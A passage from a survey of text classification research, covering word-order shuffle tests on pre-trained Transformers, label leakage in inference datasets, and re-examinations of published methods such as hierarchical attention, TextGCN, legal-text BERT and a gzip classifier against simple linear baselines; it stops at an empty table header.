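On CoLA, accuracy dropped to chance because the classifiers labeled nearly every scrambled sentence as ungrammatical. On the other five tasks, the classifiers kept 76% to 90% of their correct answers. The classifiers for all six tasks started from the same pre-trained networks, so those networks can use word order when the labels depend on it.

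Whether a classifier should change its answer when a sentence's words are reordered depends on the task. Pham and colleagues argue that a model with real understanding would reject a scrambled sentence or fall back to guessing. That seems too strict for sentiment, since a person can tell that "the film thrilling performances are 's" comes from a favorable review. The standard is fairer for question pairs. One of their altered questions reads "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which no longer matches a question about whether smoking marijuana causes lung cancer. The Quora classifiers still kept 87% of their answers after such swaps.

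Pham and colleagues also looked at what the classifiers relied on instead of word order. For SST-2 they used LIME, which estimates a word's importance by hiding random words and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. They then looked up the most important word of each review in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When that word was positive, the review's label was always positive, and when it was negative, the label was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that a single word is enough to classify at least 60% of the SST-2 examples they started from.

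For QNLI they examined RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. Fifteen heads gave their largest weights to similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever they appeared. Disabling these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. RoBERTa, a Transformer, was thus matching words, which Shen and colleagues had suggested is usually enough for sentence pairs.

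Pham and colleagues then made RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by training it, before fine-tuning, to recognize sentences in which two words had been swapped. The resulting classifiers lost far more accuracy on scrambled text, scoring 82.4% on QNLI instead of 91.1%. On normal text, they gained an average of one point on RTE and at most 0.14 points on QQP, MRPC and QNLI, and lost 0.28 points on SST-2. Pham and colleagues present this as an improvement, but in experiments by Sinha and colleagues, RTE accuracy varied by about three points from one random start to another, so even the RTE gain could be chance. Greater sensitivity to word order barely changed the scores, which is further evidence that using word order helps very little on these tasks.

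### Pre-training on scrambled text

Pham and colleagues' classifiers had all been pre-trained on normal text. Sinha and colleagues removed word order from pre-training as well. They scrambled every sentence in a corpus of books and Wikipedia so that no word stayed in its original place, pre-trained RoBERTa from scratch on the scrambled text, and then fine-tuned it on tasks in normal English.

They compared it with four other versions of the same network:

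- a normal one, pre-trained on the same text in its original order
- one without position information, which sees normal text but has no way to represent where a word stands
- one pre-trained on a stream of words drawn at random according to their frequency, which destroys any information about which words occur together
- one with no pre-training, the random-weight Transformer mentioned above

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for CoLA, where it gives the Matthews correlation. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset whose sentence pairs share most of their words, because its builders made many of the pairs by swapping words.

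| Task | Normal text | Scrambled sentences | No positions | Random words | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| MNLI, matched genres | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| CoLA | 52.5 | 31.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

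On the tasks scored by accuracy, pre-training on scrambled sentences lowered the average score by 3.3 points, and pre-training on random words lowered it by 18. Most of the benefit of pre-training on these tasks comes from learning which words occur together in a sentence. Shuffling intact runs of four words instead of single words reduced the average loss to 1.3 points. The CoLA scores are unreliable because the score of the model pre-trained on normal text varied by about 21 points between runs.

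The small loss on PAWS is surprising because a bag-of-words model should fail on it, but the scrambled-text model had position information and could learn word order from the labeled examples, which were in normal order. Sinha and colleagues checked this by scrambling the fine-tuning texts too and testing on normal ones. Accuracy barely fell on QQP and QNLI. It fell noticeably on MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC but could still exceed 80%. CoLA, RTE and PAWS depended most on word order during fine-tuning. PAWS may still be easier than it looks, since other researchers had found that the distance between swapped words gives a clue to the label.

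The model without positions is the only true bag-of-words model among the pre-trained ones, and on most tasks it did hardly better than the model with no pre-training. This doesn't mean that a bag of words contains almost nothing useful, because removing positions also causes two other problems. Self-attention treats identical inputs identically, so without positions the network must make the same prediction for every hidden word in a passage, which makes pre-training much less informative. The network also can't tell which sentence of a pair a word came from, because RoBERTa separates the two only with a marker token, and the network can no longer represent where that token is. Sinha and colleagues found that scrambling a whole passage but keeping position information gave much better results than removing the positions.

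The difference between normal and scrambled pre-training was larger on tests of grammar. In one test, the model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the scrambled-text model 59.0%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the bigram shift task of Conneau and colleagues, which tests whether a model can detect that two neighboring words have been swapped, the normal model scored 81.8% and the scrambled-text model 58.4%.

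On word content, however, the scrambled-text model scored higher, at 64.0% against 31.8% for the normal model. Conneau and colleagues had found that encoders with high word-content scores tended to do well on practical tasks, but here the normal model did better on those tasks despite its lower score. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, because it changes the whole network, while Conneau and colleagues kept their encoders fixed.

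Sinha and colleagues concluded that co-occurrence statistics largely explain the success of pre-training, but other researchers have challenged this. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) re-examined the same scrambled-text models and argued that they do represent word order. Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, argued that co-occurrence explains only part of the success. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that every type of grammatical relation was considerably harder to recover from one of these models than from normal RoBERTa. Fixed multiword expressions such as "up to" were the easiest type to recover from the normal model but among the hardest to recover from the scrambled-text one. For a classifier, these losses matter only if the labels depend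 on grammar.

### BERT without positions on topics and reviews

Simple models had done best on sentiment and topic tasks, but GLUE has only one sentiment task and no topic tasks. As part of a larger review of text classification methods, Galke and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without its position information, starting from the usual pre-trained weights both times. Without positions, BERT ignores word order, so one can compare it with an SVM that uses single words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

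| Dataset | Classes | BERT | BERT without positions | SVM on single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 discussion groups | 87.21 | 81.47 | 83.44 |
| R8 | 8 news topics | 98.03 | 97.39 | 97.49 |
| R52 | 52 news topics | 96.17 | 94.70 | 94.70 |
| Ohsumed | 23 groups of diseases | 71.46 | 65.18 | 67.40 |
| Film reviews | positive or negative | 86.61 | 80.35 | 76.36 |

On the news topics, word order added at most 1.5 points to BERT's score. On the other three datasets, removing position information lowered the score by about six points, which is expected for film reviews but a lot for newsgroups and medical abstracts. In Shen and colleagues' shuffle test, by comparison, an LSTM's score did not fall on Yahoo topics. The six-point drop probably overstates the value of word order, because BERT's pre-trained weights had adapted to position information and work less well without it.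 The SVM, which never had position information, beat the position-free BERT by about two points on both newsgroups and medical abstracts. BERT is also at a disadvantage on 20 Newsgroups because it uses only the first 512 tokens of a post, and many posts are longer.

BERT without positions clearly beat the SVM on only one dataset, film reviews, where it led by four points. Neither model could use word order, so the difference most likely comes from what BERT had learned about words in pre-training. On these figures, about six points of BERT's ten-point lead over the SVM on film reviews depend on word order, and the other four do not. Earlier comparisons between bag-of-words models and neural networks could not separate these two parts.

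Galke and colleagues also added copies of the training texts with the words shuffled, which should discourage a model from relying on word order. BERT's accuracy rose on two datasets and fell on three, by less than a percentage point each time.

### Labels that leak through one sentence

A shuffle test keeps all the words, but a cruder test removes half of the input. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The answer depends on both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing.

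In natural language inference datasets, the people who write the hypotheses can leave clues to the label in them. If writers asked for a contradiction often add "not" or "nobody", a linear classifier can learn that those words predict the label "contradiction", whatever the premise is. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues tested for such clues by training fastText on hypotheses alone. Around the same time, several other groups showed that models can do well on crowd-written datasets by exploiting such clues, without solving the intended task.

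Wang and colleagues used the same method to check 1,100 inference examples they had written for GLUE. They made each pair by slightly editing a real sentence, so the two sentences shared most of their words. They trained one fastText classifier on SNLI hypotheses and one on MNLI hypotheses. The classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% of the new examples right, close to the one in three expected from guessing, so the clues they had learned from SNLI and MNLI did not help.

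Full models had trouble with these examples too. Scores on this set are correlations, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. CBoW scored 9, the LSTM 21 and the best baseline 28, while six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample. This makes the good scores of simple models on SNLI and MNLI look less impressive. Some of their accuracy may have come from the hypothesis alone and some from matching words, and neither helps much when the two sentences are nearly identical.

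### A model that ignores order or a benchmark that doesn't need it

When a bag-of-words model ties with a Transformer, or a Transformer scores about as well on text with its words scrambled, the Transformer may be unable to use word order, or it may be able to but have little need for it on that benchmark. In the second case, the benchmark is a poor test of word order, and the result does not show a weakness in the model.

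A small drop in performance after scrambling the test sentences could mean either that the model cannot use word order or that the task rarely requires it. Testing the same kind of model on a task where it does depend on order can separate these explanations. CoLA is one such task, and so is filling in missing words, which BERT was originally trained to do. In *What BERT is not* (2019), scrambling the first sentence of a short passage notably reduced how often BERT predicted the missing word, although some of its correct answers survived. BERT can therefore use word order, so small drops on tasks like QNLI or SST-2 must occur mostly because those tasks rarely require it.

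A benchmark's weakness can still become a weakness of the models trained on it. The Quora classifiers often labeled a question and a scrambled version of it as duplicates. They started from networks that could use word order, but their training data rarely contained pairs that differed only in word order, so training did little to teach them that it matters. A tie with a bag-of-words baseline on QQP is therefore a good guide to how such a classifier will behave on other data, even if a different dataset could have taught it to use word order.

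Training on scrambled texts and testing on normal ones gives more information about the benchmark. If accuracy falls, as it did on PAWS and RTE, word order is useful for the task. If it doesn't fall, as on QQP, either the task doesn't need word order or the model failed to use it even when trained on normal texts, as may have happened with Shen and colleagues' weak LSTM on SNLI.

Word order may also be largely redundant in ordinary text. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested how well GPT-2 could predict the next word when it was given the most recent words only as an unordered bag. The bag contained almost as much information as the ordered sequence, which the paper describes as a finding about language as much as about language models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*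 (2026), which scrambled text in five languages, described such multilingual tests as still rare.

Researchers have since run shuffle tests on large language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave such models finished chains of reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the answers. The models still got 62% to 90% right when all the words of the reasoning were scrambled, but at most 2.7% when random words replaced them, no better than with no reasoning at all. A model that had only been pre-trained handled scrambling about as well as an instruction-tuned version, so the ability probably comes from pre-training. The models only had to extract an answer from existing reasoning, which is much easier than producing the reasoning, and a scrambled text may still contain the answer or the numbers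 that lead to it.

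## 2019 to 2023: Published advances re-tested against simple classifiers

After 2018, researchers kept proposing more elaborate text classifiers, usually reporting gains over earlier networks. When other groups re-ran some of these comparisons with simpler classifiers added or better tuned, much of the published gain disappeared, for reasons that differed from case to case.

### Hierarchical attention against a plain LSTM

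The hierarchical attention network (HAN) was a popular design for long documents. It uses attention to combine word states into sentence vectors, then does the same with the sentences to get a document vector. Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification*, doubted that documents need this extra structure. They reimplemented HAN, Kim's CNN, and XML-CNN, which is similar to Kim's network but has wider filters and one more layer. They also ran the original code of SGM, which generates a document's labels one after another, as a translation system generates words.

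They compared these with a single-layer bidirectional LSTM with max-pooling. Its only refinements were methods for preventing overfitting, borrowed from language modeling. These methods removed some words at random during training, switched off some of the connections between one LSTM state and the next, and averaged the network's weights over recent training steps to smooth out noise. The simplest baselines were a logistic regression and a linear SVM on TF-IDF weights, both with the default settings of a standard software library.

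Two of the four datasets allow several labels per text: Reuters, with news stories on 90 topics, and AAPD, with abstracts of academic papers in 54 subjects. The other two involve predicting a rating. Yelp has five classes and this version of IMDB has ten, whereas earlier comparisons used a two-class IMDB set. The table gives test micro-F1 for Reuters and AAPD and test accuracy for Yelp and IMDB. Most neural scores are averages over five runs, but the last row is from a single run in *DocBERT* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers.

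| Model | Reuters | AAPD | IMDB, ten ratings | Yelp, stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 74.8 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 60.9 |
| Linear SVM, TF-IDF | 86.1 | 69.1 | 42.4 | 59.6 |
| Kim's CNN | 80.8 | 51.4 | 42.7 | 66.1 |
| XML-CNN | 86.2 | 68.7 | not tested | not tested |
| SGM | 78.8 | 71.0 (copied) | not tested | not tested |
| HAN | 85.2 | 68.0 | 51.2 | 67.9 |
| LSTM, not regularized | 84.9 | 69.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
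| LSTM, regularized | 87.0 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| BERT-large | 90.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | 72.5 |

The regularized LSTM beat the hierarchical attention network (HAN) on all four datasets, and the LSTM without regularization beat it on three. On these datasets, HAN's hierarchy and attention therefore gave it no advantage over a regularized LSTM with max-pooling.

The SVM beat HAN, Kim's CNN and the unregularized LSTM on Reuters, and came within 1.5 points of the regularized LSTM on both topic datasets. On the rating datasets, it trailed the regularized LSTM by nine to ten points. Part of that gap may exist because the linear models used only single words. When Joulin and colleagues added bigrams to fastText, its score rose by 3.5 points on another Yelp star-rating task. Logistic regression, using the same TF-IDF features as the SVM, scored 11 points below it on Reuters but slightly above it on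 the rating datasets, so testing only one of the two could have given a misleading baseline.

Adhikari and colleagues' version of Kim's CNN scored about five points higher on both IMDB and Yelp than the 37.6% and 61.0% reported in a 2015 paper. HAN's published score on Yelp was 70.5%, 9.5 points above the CNN's published score. When Adhikari and colleagues ran both models on the same data, HAN led by 1.8 points.

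Different data may explain some of this. Researchers had not agreed on how to split the IMDB and Yelp reviews into training and test sets, and many papers didn't report the split they used. Adhikari and colleagues could not find the split HAN's designers had used, so they made a new random split in the same proportions. They could not rule out that the new split caused the differences.

"Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification" (2019) could not reproduce SGM's score on AAPD, even with the original code and data split. SGM's designers did not answer emails, so the paper reports their published 71.0. That figure was a maximum, while the regularized LSTM's 70.5 was an average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a few of the LSTM's runs reached the best published level. SGM's half-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better model.

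BERT did better than all of these models, but only after careful tuning. It needed 30 training passes through the Reuters data. After four, the number its designers had suggested, it scored below even the weak logistic regression. On IMDB, it scored below the LSTM when reviews were cut off at 256 tokens instead of 512.

*DocBERT* also trained the small LSTM to imitate BERT-large's class probabilities as well as to predict the correct labels, using training sets that were in most cases enlarged with altered copies of the texts. On Reuters, the LSTM's score rose from 87.0 to 88.9, almost equal to the smaller BERT's 89.0, with about a thirtieth of the parameters and at least 40 times the speed. The LSTM could evidently represent a better classifier than it had learned from the labels alone. On Yelp, it gained less than a point and stayed 2.6 points behind the smaller BERT.

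### How TextGCN builds a graph from a collection of texts

Another group of methods turns a whole collection of texts into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Yao, Mao and Luo (2018) introduced the best-known of these methods, TextGCN, in *Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. According to Wang, Ding and Han (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Text Classification*, TextGCN was the first to treat text classification as labeling the nodes of such a graph, and it inspired many later methods.

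TextGCN has a node for every document and a node for every word in the vocabulary. An edge joins a document to each word it contains, with the TF-IDF weight of that word in that document. Edges between words depend on how often two words occur near each other. The program slides a window of 20 words over all the documents, counts the windows that contain each word and each pair, and computes the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

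PMI(i, j) = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))]

p(i) is the share of windows that contain word i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both words. Suppose there are 10,000 windows, "heart" occurs in 200 of them, "valve" in 100, and both in 50. By chance they would share two windows, so the ratio of actual to expected is 25 and the PMI is log 25, or about 3.2. Pairs with a PMI of zero or less get no edge.

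A graph convolutional network then computes class scores for every node in two layers:

H = ReLU(Ã · W₀)
Z = softmax(Ã · H · W₁)

Ã contains the edge weights, including an edge from each node to itself, rescaled so that nodes with many edges don't dominate. W₀ holds a learned row of 200 numbers for each node. In the first layer, a node's new vector is a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbors' rows, with negative values set to zero. The second layer sums over the neighbors again and turns the result into a probability for each class. No edge joins two documents, but after two layers information can pass from one document through a shared word to another.

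TextGCN makes almost no use of word order, because it weights the edges between a document and its words by TF-IDF. Order affects only the word-to-word edges, by influencing which words share a window. TextGCN is therefore close to a bag-of-words classifier with added word co-occurrence statistics.

Yao and colleagues tested TextGCN on 20 Newsgroups, the R8 and R52 news topics, the Ohsumed medical abstracts, and one-sentence film reviews. It had the highest average accuracy on all but the film reviews, where a CNN with pre-trained word vectors was a point better. They ran the baselines with the default settings from the original papers or code. On 20 Newsgroups, TextGCN scored 86.34%, and the next best model, a pooling model of the kind Shen and colleagues had proposed, scored 85.16%.

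### Why the test documents matter

The TextGCN graph contains the test documents as well as the training documents. For 20 Newsgroups it has 61,603 nodes, consisting of 42,757 words and 18,846 documents, of which 7,532 are test documents. The program never uses the test labels, but it counts the words of the test documents in the TF-IDF and PMI statistics. The first layer also sums over every document that contains a given word, so training adjusts that layer's weights for the test documents along with all the others.

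Transductive methods use unlabeled test items in training, while inductive methods learn only from the training set. Transductive learning is legitimate when someone only needs labels for a fixed archive of documents. But a document that arrives later has no row in W₀, so TextGCN cannot classify it without a new graph and new training. The comparison was also unequal, because a linear classifier or a CNN learned only from the training documents. This difference in available data is largest on Ohsumed, which has 4,043 test documents and 3,357 training documents.

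Ragesh, Sellamanickam and colleagues (2020), in *HeteGCN*, adapted TextGCN to the inductive setting. They represented new documents with the word vectors that the network had learned, ignoring any word not in the training data. The table shows how this affected its accuracy. The first row comes from Yao and colleagues, the next three from Ragesh and colleagues, and the rest from the review by Galke and colleagues, whose latest version covers methods published up to May 2026. WideMLP is a network with one wide hidden layer that takes plain word counts as input.

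| Model | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGCN, with test documents | 86.34 | 97.07 | 93.56 | 68.36 | 76.74 |
| TextGCN, without test documents | 80.88 | 94.00 | 89.39 | 56.32 | 74.60 |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 83.70 | 93.33 | 90.65 | 61.14 | 76.28 |
| HeteGCN | 84.59 | 97.17 | 93.89 | 63.79 | 75.62 |
| WideMLP, word counts | 83.31 | 97.27 | 93.89 | 63.95 | 76.72 |
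| Linear SVM, word trigrams | 83.39 | 97.21 | 93.85 | 69.30 | 77.35 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.60 | 98.30 | 97.10 | 75.94 | 89.98 |

When trained without the test documents, TextGCN lost between 2 and 12 points, most on Ohsumed. Logistic regression then beat it on four of the five datasets, and WideMLP beat it on all five. Some of the drop may come from the adaptation, since Ragesh and colleagues point out that the adapted TextGCN represents a document differently in training and in testing. The inductive scores of their own model, HeteGCN, don't have this problem, because its best-known version learns vectors only for words. HeteGCN beat TextGCN on every dataset but beat the trigram SVM only on 20 Newsgroups and, narrowly, on R52.

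The trigram SVM, which was trained without the test documents and ran with default settings, slightly exceeded TextGCN's original scores on every dataset except 20 Newsgroups. Yao and colleagues had included a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights in the original comparison, but it reached only 54.66% on Ohsumed and 86.95% on R52. Ragesh and colleagues got 61.14% and 90.65% from the same kind of model, so the original linear baseline was too weak.

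Galke and Scherp had already questioned these graphs in *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (2021), which grew into the longer review. They compared 16 methods, running seven themselves and taking the other scores from the literature. Nearly three years after BERT's release, they found no published BERT scores to include. Papers on graph methods had compared them with one another and with LSTMs and CNNs, but not with BERT, the strongest classifier available.

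In the review, Galke and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason for the weak results, the data processing inequality. If a program computes a graph G from a text T, then G can't contain more information about the label Y than T does:

I(Y; G) ≤ I(Y; T)

Even if a graph computed from a text adds no new information, it could still help a classifier. TF-IDF weights are also computed from the text, and they help because they put its information in a form that a classifier can learn from more easily. A graph that includes other documents also contains more information than the one text, which is how TextGCN gained from the test set. The scores are stronger evidence against such graphs. Galke and colleagues note that graphs do help when their edges carry information from outside the text, such as citations between scientific papers.

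### Graphs combined with BERT, and BERT baselines that were too low

Later graph methods often included a pre-trained language model. In *Connecting the Dots* (2023), Bugueño and de Melo attribute the good results of two such methods mostly to BERT. They also combined graph networks with several kinds of word vectors, but on most datasets these models hardly competed with a fine-tuned BERT.

Measuring how much the graph adds to a language model requires a comparison with the same model, tuned equally well, without the graph. Galke and colleagues found that this baseline was often poor. With supposedly the same model, dataset and train-test split, other papers reported accuracies from 60.46% to 70.53% for BERT on Ohsumed, and Galke and colleagues reached 73.54%.

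The lowest figure comes from the paper on GLTC, a graph method, which reported only 60.46% for BERT on Ohsumed and 76.13% on film reviews. GLTC scored 71.82% and 80.29%, so it seemed to lead by about 11 and 4 points. Against the best BERT runs by Galke and colleagues, it trailed by 1.7 points on Ohsumed and 6.6 on film reviews. The GLTC paper does not give BERT's learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Galke and colleagues suspect that a poorly chosen rate caused the low scores. Unusual preprocessing of the texts may also have contributed.

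The ConTextING paper reported 72.53% on Ohsumed for its model, which combines a graph network with RoBERTa, and 69.86% for plain RoBERTa. Galke and colleagues got 75.08% from plain RoBERTa with a higher learning rate. On film reviews, however, ConTextING scored 89.43%, slightly above the 88.68% they got from plain RoBERTa.

The learning rate affects accuracy considerably, even within the normal range. When Galke and colleagues lowered BERT's learning rate from 5 · 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 · 10⁻⁵ and changed nothing else, its accuracy on Ohsumed rose by two points. Many gains that papers report for new architectures are no larger.

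Apart from some scores for prompted GPT-3.5, fine-tuned transformers still lead on most of these datasets. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, beat the best bag-of-words or n-gram model by less than half a point on R8, about two points on 20 Newsgroups and R52, and more than six on Ohsumed. The gap was by far the widest on film reviews, at 12.6 points, as expected for a task that depends on both word order and prior knowledge of words.

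MHGAT, a graph method, has the highest score on 20 Newsgroups at 92.68%, five points above DeBERTa. Unlike TextGCN, it adds edges that represent word positions. Galke and colleagues could not verify the result because they found no source code and could not reach its designers. MHGAT scored below DeBERTa on the other four datasets, trailing it by almost 12 points on film reviews.

### Legal documents longer than BERT can read

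In the graph comparisons, the strong classifier was missing or badly tuned. LexGLUE, a legal-text benchmark that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022, did include a strong linear classifier, an SVM on TF-IDF weights. However, they focused more on BERT and its relatives and reported no training time for the SVM.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, noticed that the SVM had come close to BERT on three of the six classification tasks and had clearly beaten it on a fourth, SCOTUS, which consists of US Supreme Court opinions sorted by subject. The SVM scored 78.2 on SCOTUS and BERT scored 68.3. Two versions of BERT adapted to legal language also scored lower than the SVM, at 76.4 and 76.6.

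They then trained both kinds of model again, as someone with a new dataset would. Their linear models used only single words. The basic version trains one SVM per label, which separates texts with that label from all the others, and assigns every label whose score is above zero. This works badly for rare labels, because an SVM that has seen very few positive examples tends to give almost every text a negative score. One remedy is to add a constant to each label's score:

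score′(c) = score(c) + Δ(c)

The program chooses Δ(c) by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the training set and checking on the rest. On ECtHR (A), a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the adjustment raised micro-F1 from 64.0 to 68.6. It is harder to apply to BERT, which learns all labels together in one network.

The table gives micro-F1 and, in the last two columns, the training times of Lin and colleagues.

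| Dataset | SVM, 2022 | SVM, adjusted scores | BERT, direct run | BERT, 2022 | SVM, time | BERT, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 64.5 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 59 s | 5 h 8 min |
| ECtHR (B) | 74.6 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 | 1 min | 5 h 51 min |
| SCOTUS | 78.2 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 2 min 11 s | 3 h 21 min |
| EUR-LEX | 71.3 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 28 min | 38 h 14 min |
| LEDGAR | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 3 min 26 s | 43 h 48 min |
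| UNFAIR-ToS | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 3 s | 4 h 5 min |

On the two European Court tasks, the direct BERT run scored nearly ten points below the 2022 BERT scores and well below the adjusted SVM, because it read only the first 512 tokens of each long document. Chalkidis and colleagues had split each case into as many as 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, run BERT on each segment and combined the results with a second, smaller transformer. This method covers up to 8,192 tokens. Lin and colleagues reproduced the earlier scores when they followed the same procedure.

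Someone who ran only BERT on ECtHR (A) would have had no reason to think its score of 61.9 was low. The SVM, a linear model that trains in a minute, scored 68.6, which would have prompted a search for the mistake. With the mistake corrected, BERT led the SVM by 2.6 points on ECtHR (A) and 3.6 on ECtHR (B). On macro-F1, which gives rare labels more weight, the SVM still led on ECtHR (A), with 64.9 against 63.6.

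BERT scored only 68.3 on SCOTUS even though Chalkidis and colleagues split those documents into segments too, so truncation doesn't explain the result. Legal vocabulary is a more likely reason, since the two versions of BERT adapted to legal language scored about eight points higher than ordinary BERT. Lin and colleagues suggest that long documents contain enough informative words for TF-IDF to work well. The results on UNFAIR-ToS, a set of clauses from online terms of service, are weak evidence about either kind of model, because about 89% of the texts have no label, which probably helps every model score around 95.

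The linear methods are much faster than BERT, but Lin and colleagues overstate the gap when they call all of them hundreds of times faster. By their own figures, the adjusted SVM was about 90 times as fast on SCOTUS and about 80 times as fast on EUR-LEX. Their BERT times include a search for good settings on four GPUs, while the SVM ran on a CPU. Chalkidis and colleagues, who used fixed settings, needed 1 hour 24 minutes for BERT on SCOTUS.

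### File compression as a classifier

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues proposed a classifier with no trained weights. It uses gzip, a common program that makes files smaller by replacing a repeated string of characters with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. If two texts share many words and phrases, compressing them together produces a file only slightly larger than compressing one of them alone.

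The method turns this into a distance between texts. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x followed by y. The normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose a new article x compresses to 300 bytes, and two training articles, y and z, compress to 400 bytes each. If x and y together compress to 520 bytes, the distance between them is (520 − 300)/400 = 0.55. If x and z together compress to 640 bytes, the distance is (640 − 300)/400 = 0.85, so x is closer to y. The classifier computes the distance from a new text to every training text, finds the k nearest and predicts their most common label.

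Jiang and colleagues reported that this method competed with many trained neural networks. They also reported that it beat BERT on five datasets unlike the text BERT was pre-trained on, including news in African languages with few digital resources. These results would be remarkable if correct, because the method relies on a program from the early 1990s.

The classifier used the two nearest texts (k = 2), so it needed a rule for breaking ties when their labels differed. In July 2023 the programmer Ken Schutte examined the published code and found that it counted a tie as correct if either label was right. This measures how often the right label is among the top two, which is an easier test than the accuracy measured for BERT and the other trained networks, which were scored on a single label.

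The size of the error depends on how often the neighbors disagree. Let a be the share of test texts for which both neighbors have the right label, and b the share for which exactly one does. Breaking ties at random gives an expected accuracy of a + b/2, while the published code gives a + b. If a is 70% and b is 20%, the true accuracy is 80% and the reported one is 90%. The inflation of b/2 is small on easy datasets, where neighbors usually agree, and large on hard ones. After the correction, gzip's scores fell by several points on some of the datasets that had attracted the most attention.

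In a short 2023 reply, Opitz asked whether the gzip method needed compression. Opitz kept the nearest-neighbor step but replaced the compression distance with a measure of how many words two texts share. This bag-of-words matching did about as well as gzip or better, and ran faster. Gzip was therefore probably detecting mostly shared vocabulary.

Speed matters for such methods because they do all their work at prediction time. On AG News, with 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts, the classifier has to compress 912 million pairs. A linear classifier trains once, in seconds, and then needs only one weight per word of the new text.

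Nearest-neighbor compression also looks weaker beside an ordinary linear model. Galke and colleagues list LFTC, a compression classifier that uses only the nearest text, so two labels can't tie. It scored 81.4% on 20 Newsgroups, 96.5% on R8, 90.6% on R52 and 43.5% on Ohsumed. Logistic regression on TF-IDF weights did better on 20 Newsgroups, matched LFTC on R52 and scored almost 18 points higher on Ohsumed. LFTC led by three points on R8.

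### Five different faults

These cases involve five distinct faults, and the size of their effects can be compared.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or weak baseline | BERT on Ohsumed in the GLTC paper | 60.5 instead of 73.5 |
| Copied scores | Kim's CNN on Yelp stars | 61.0 instead of 66.1 |
| Unequal access to test data | TextGCN on Ohsumed | 68.4 with the test documents, 56.3 without |
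| Truncated input | BERT on ECtHR (A) | 61.9 instead of 71.2 |
| Faulty metric | gzip with two neighbors | too high by half the share of texts with one right neighbor |

Weak baselines and copied scores make a new method look better because they lower its rivals' scores, while access to the test documents and a lenient metric raise its own. Truncation instead hurt BERT, the more complex model, and correcting it restored BERT's lead. Comparison with a simple baseline can therefore reveal a badly run transformer as well as an unfounded claim of progress.

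A careful reader can spot some of the faults. Papers often mark copied scores, and the description of TextGCN states that the test documents are part of the graph. Researchers found the tie-breaking rule only because Jiang and colleagues had published their code. Finding the low BERT scores took new training runs, because the GLTC paper did not report the learning rate, which might have revealed them.

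## 2023 to 2026: Large language models against TF-IDF classifiers

Most of the strongest classifiers in the earlier re-tests were pre-trained models of about 100 million weights, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Large language models have billions of weights and are trained mainly to predict the next word in huge collections of text. Researchers turn them into classifiers either by fine-tuning, as with BERT, or by prompting, which means describing the classes in words, sometimes with a few labeled examples, without changing the weights. A prompted model therefore needs few or no labeled texts, whereas a linear classifier on TF-IDF features needs them for training.

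### Fine-tuned models on 22 datasets

*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets. Three used TF-IDF weights: a linear SVM, logistic regression, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Four were smaller pre-trained models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Five were open large language models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. To fine-tune the large models on one graphics processor, the researchers used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights in compressed form and trains small added matrices.

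They split each dataset into ten parts (five for the three largest), then tested every classifier on each part after training it on the others. They compared the results using paired t-tests with a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Without the correction, eleven independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 43% chance of at least one false positive. The tests still overstate certainty a little, because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their texts.

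The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Linear SVM | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 minus SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
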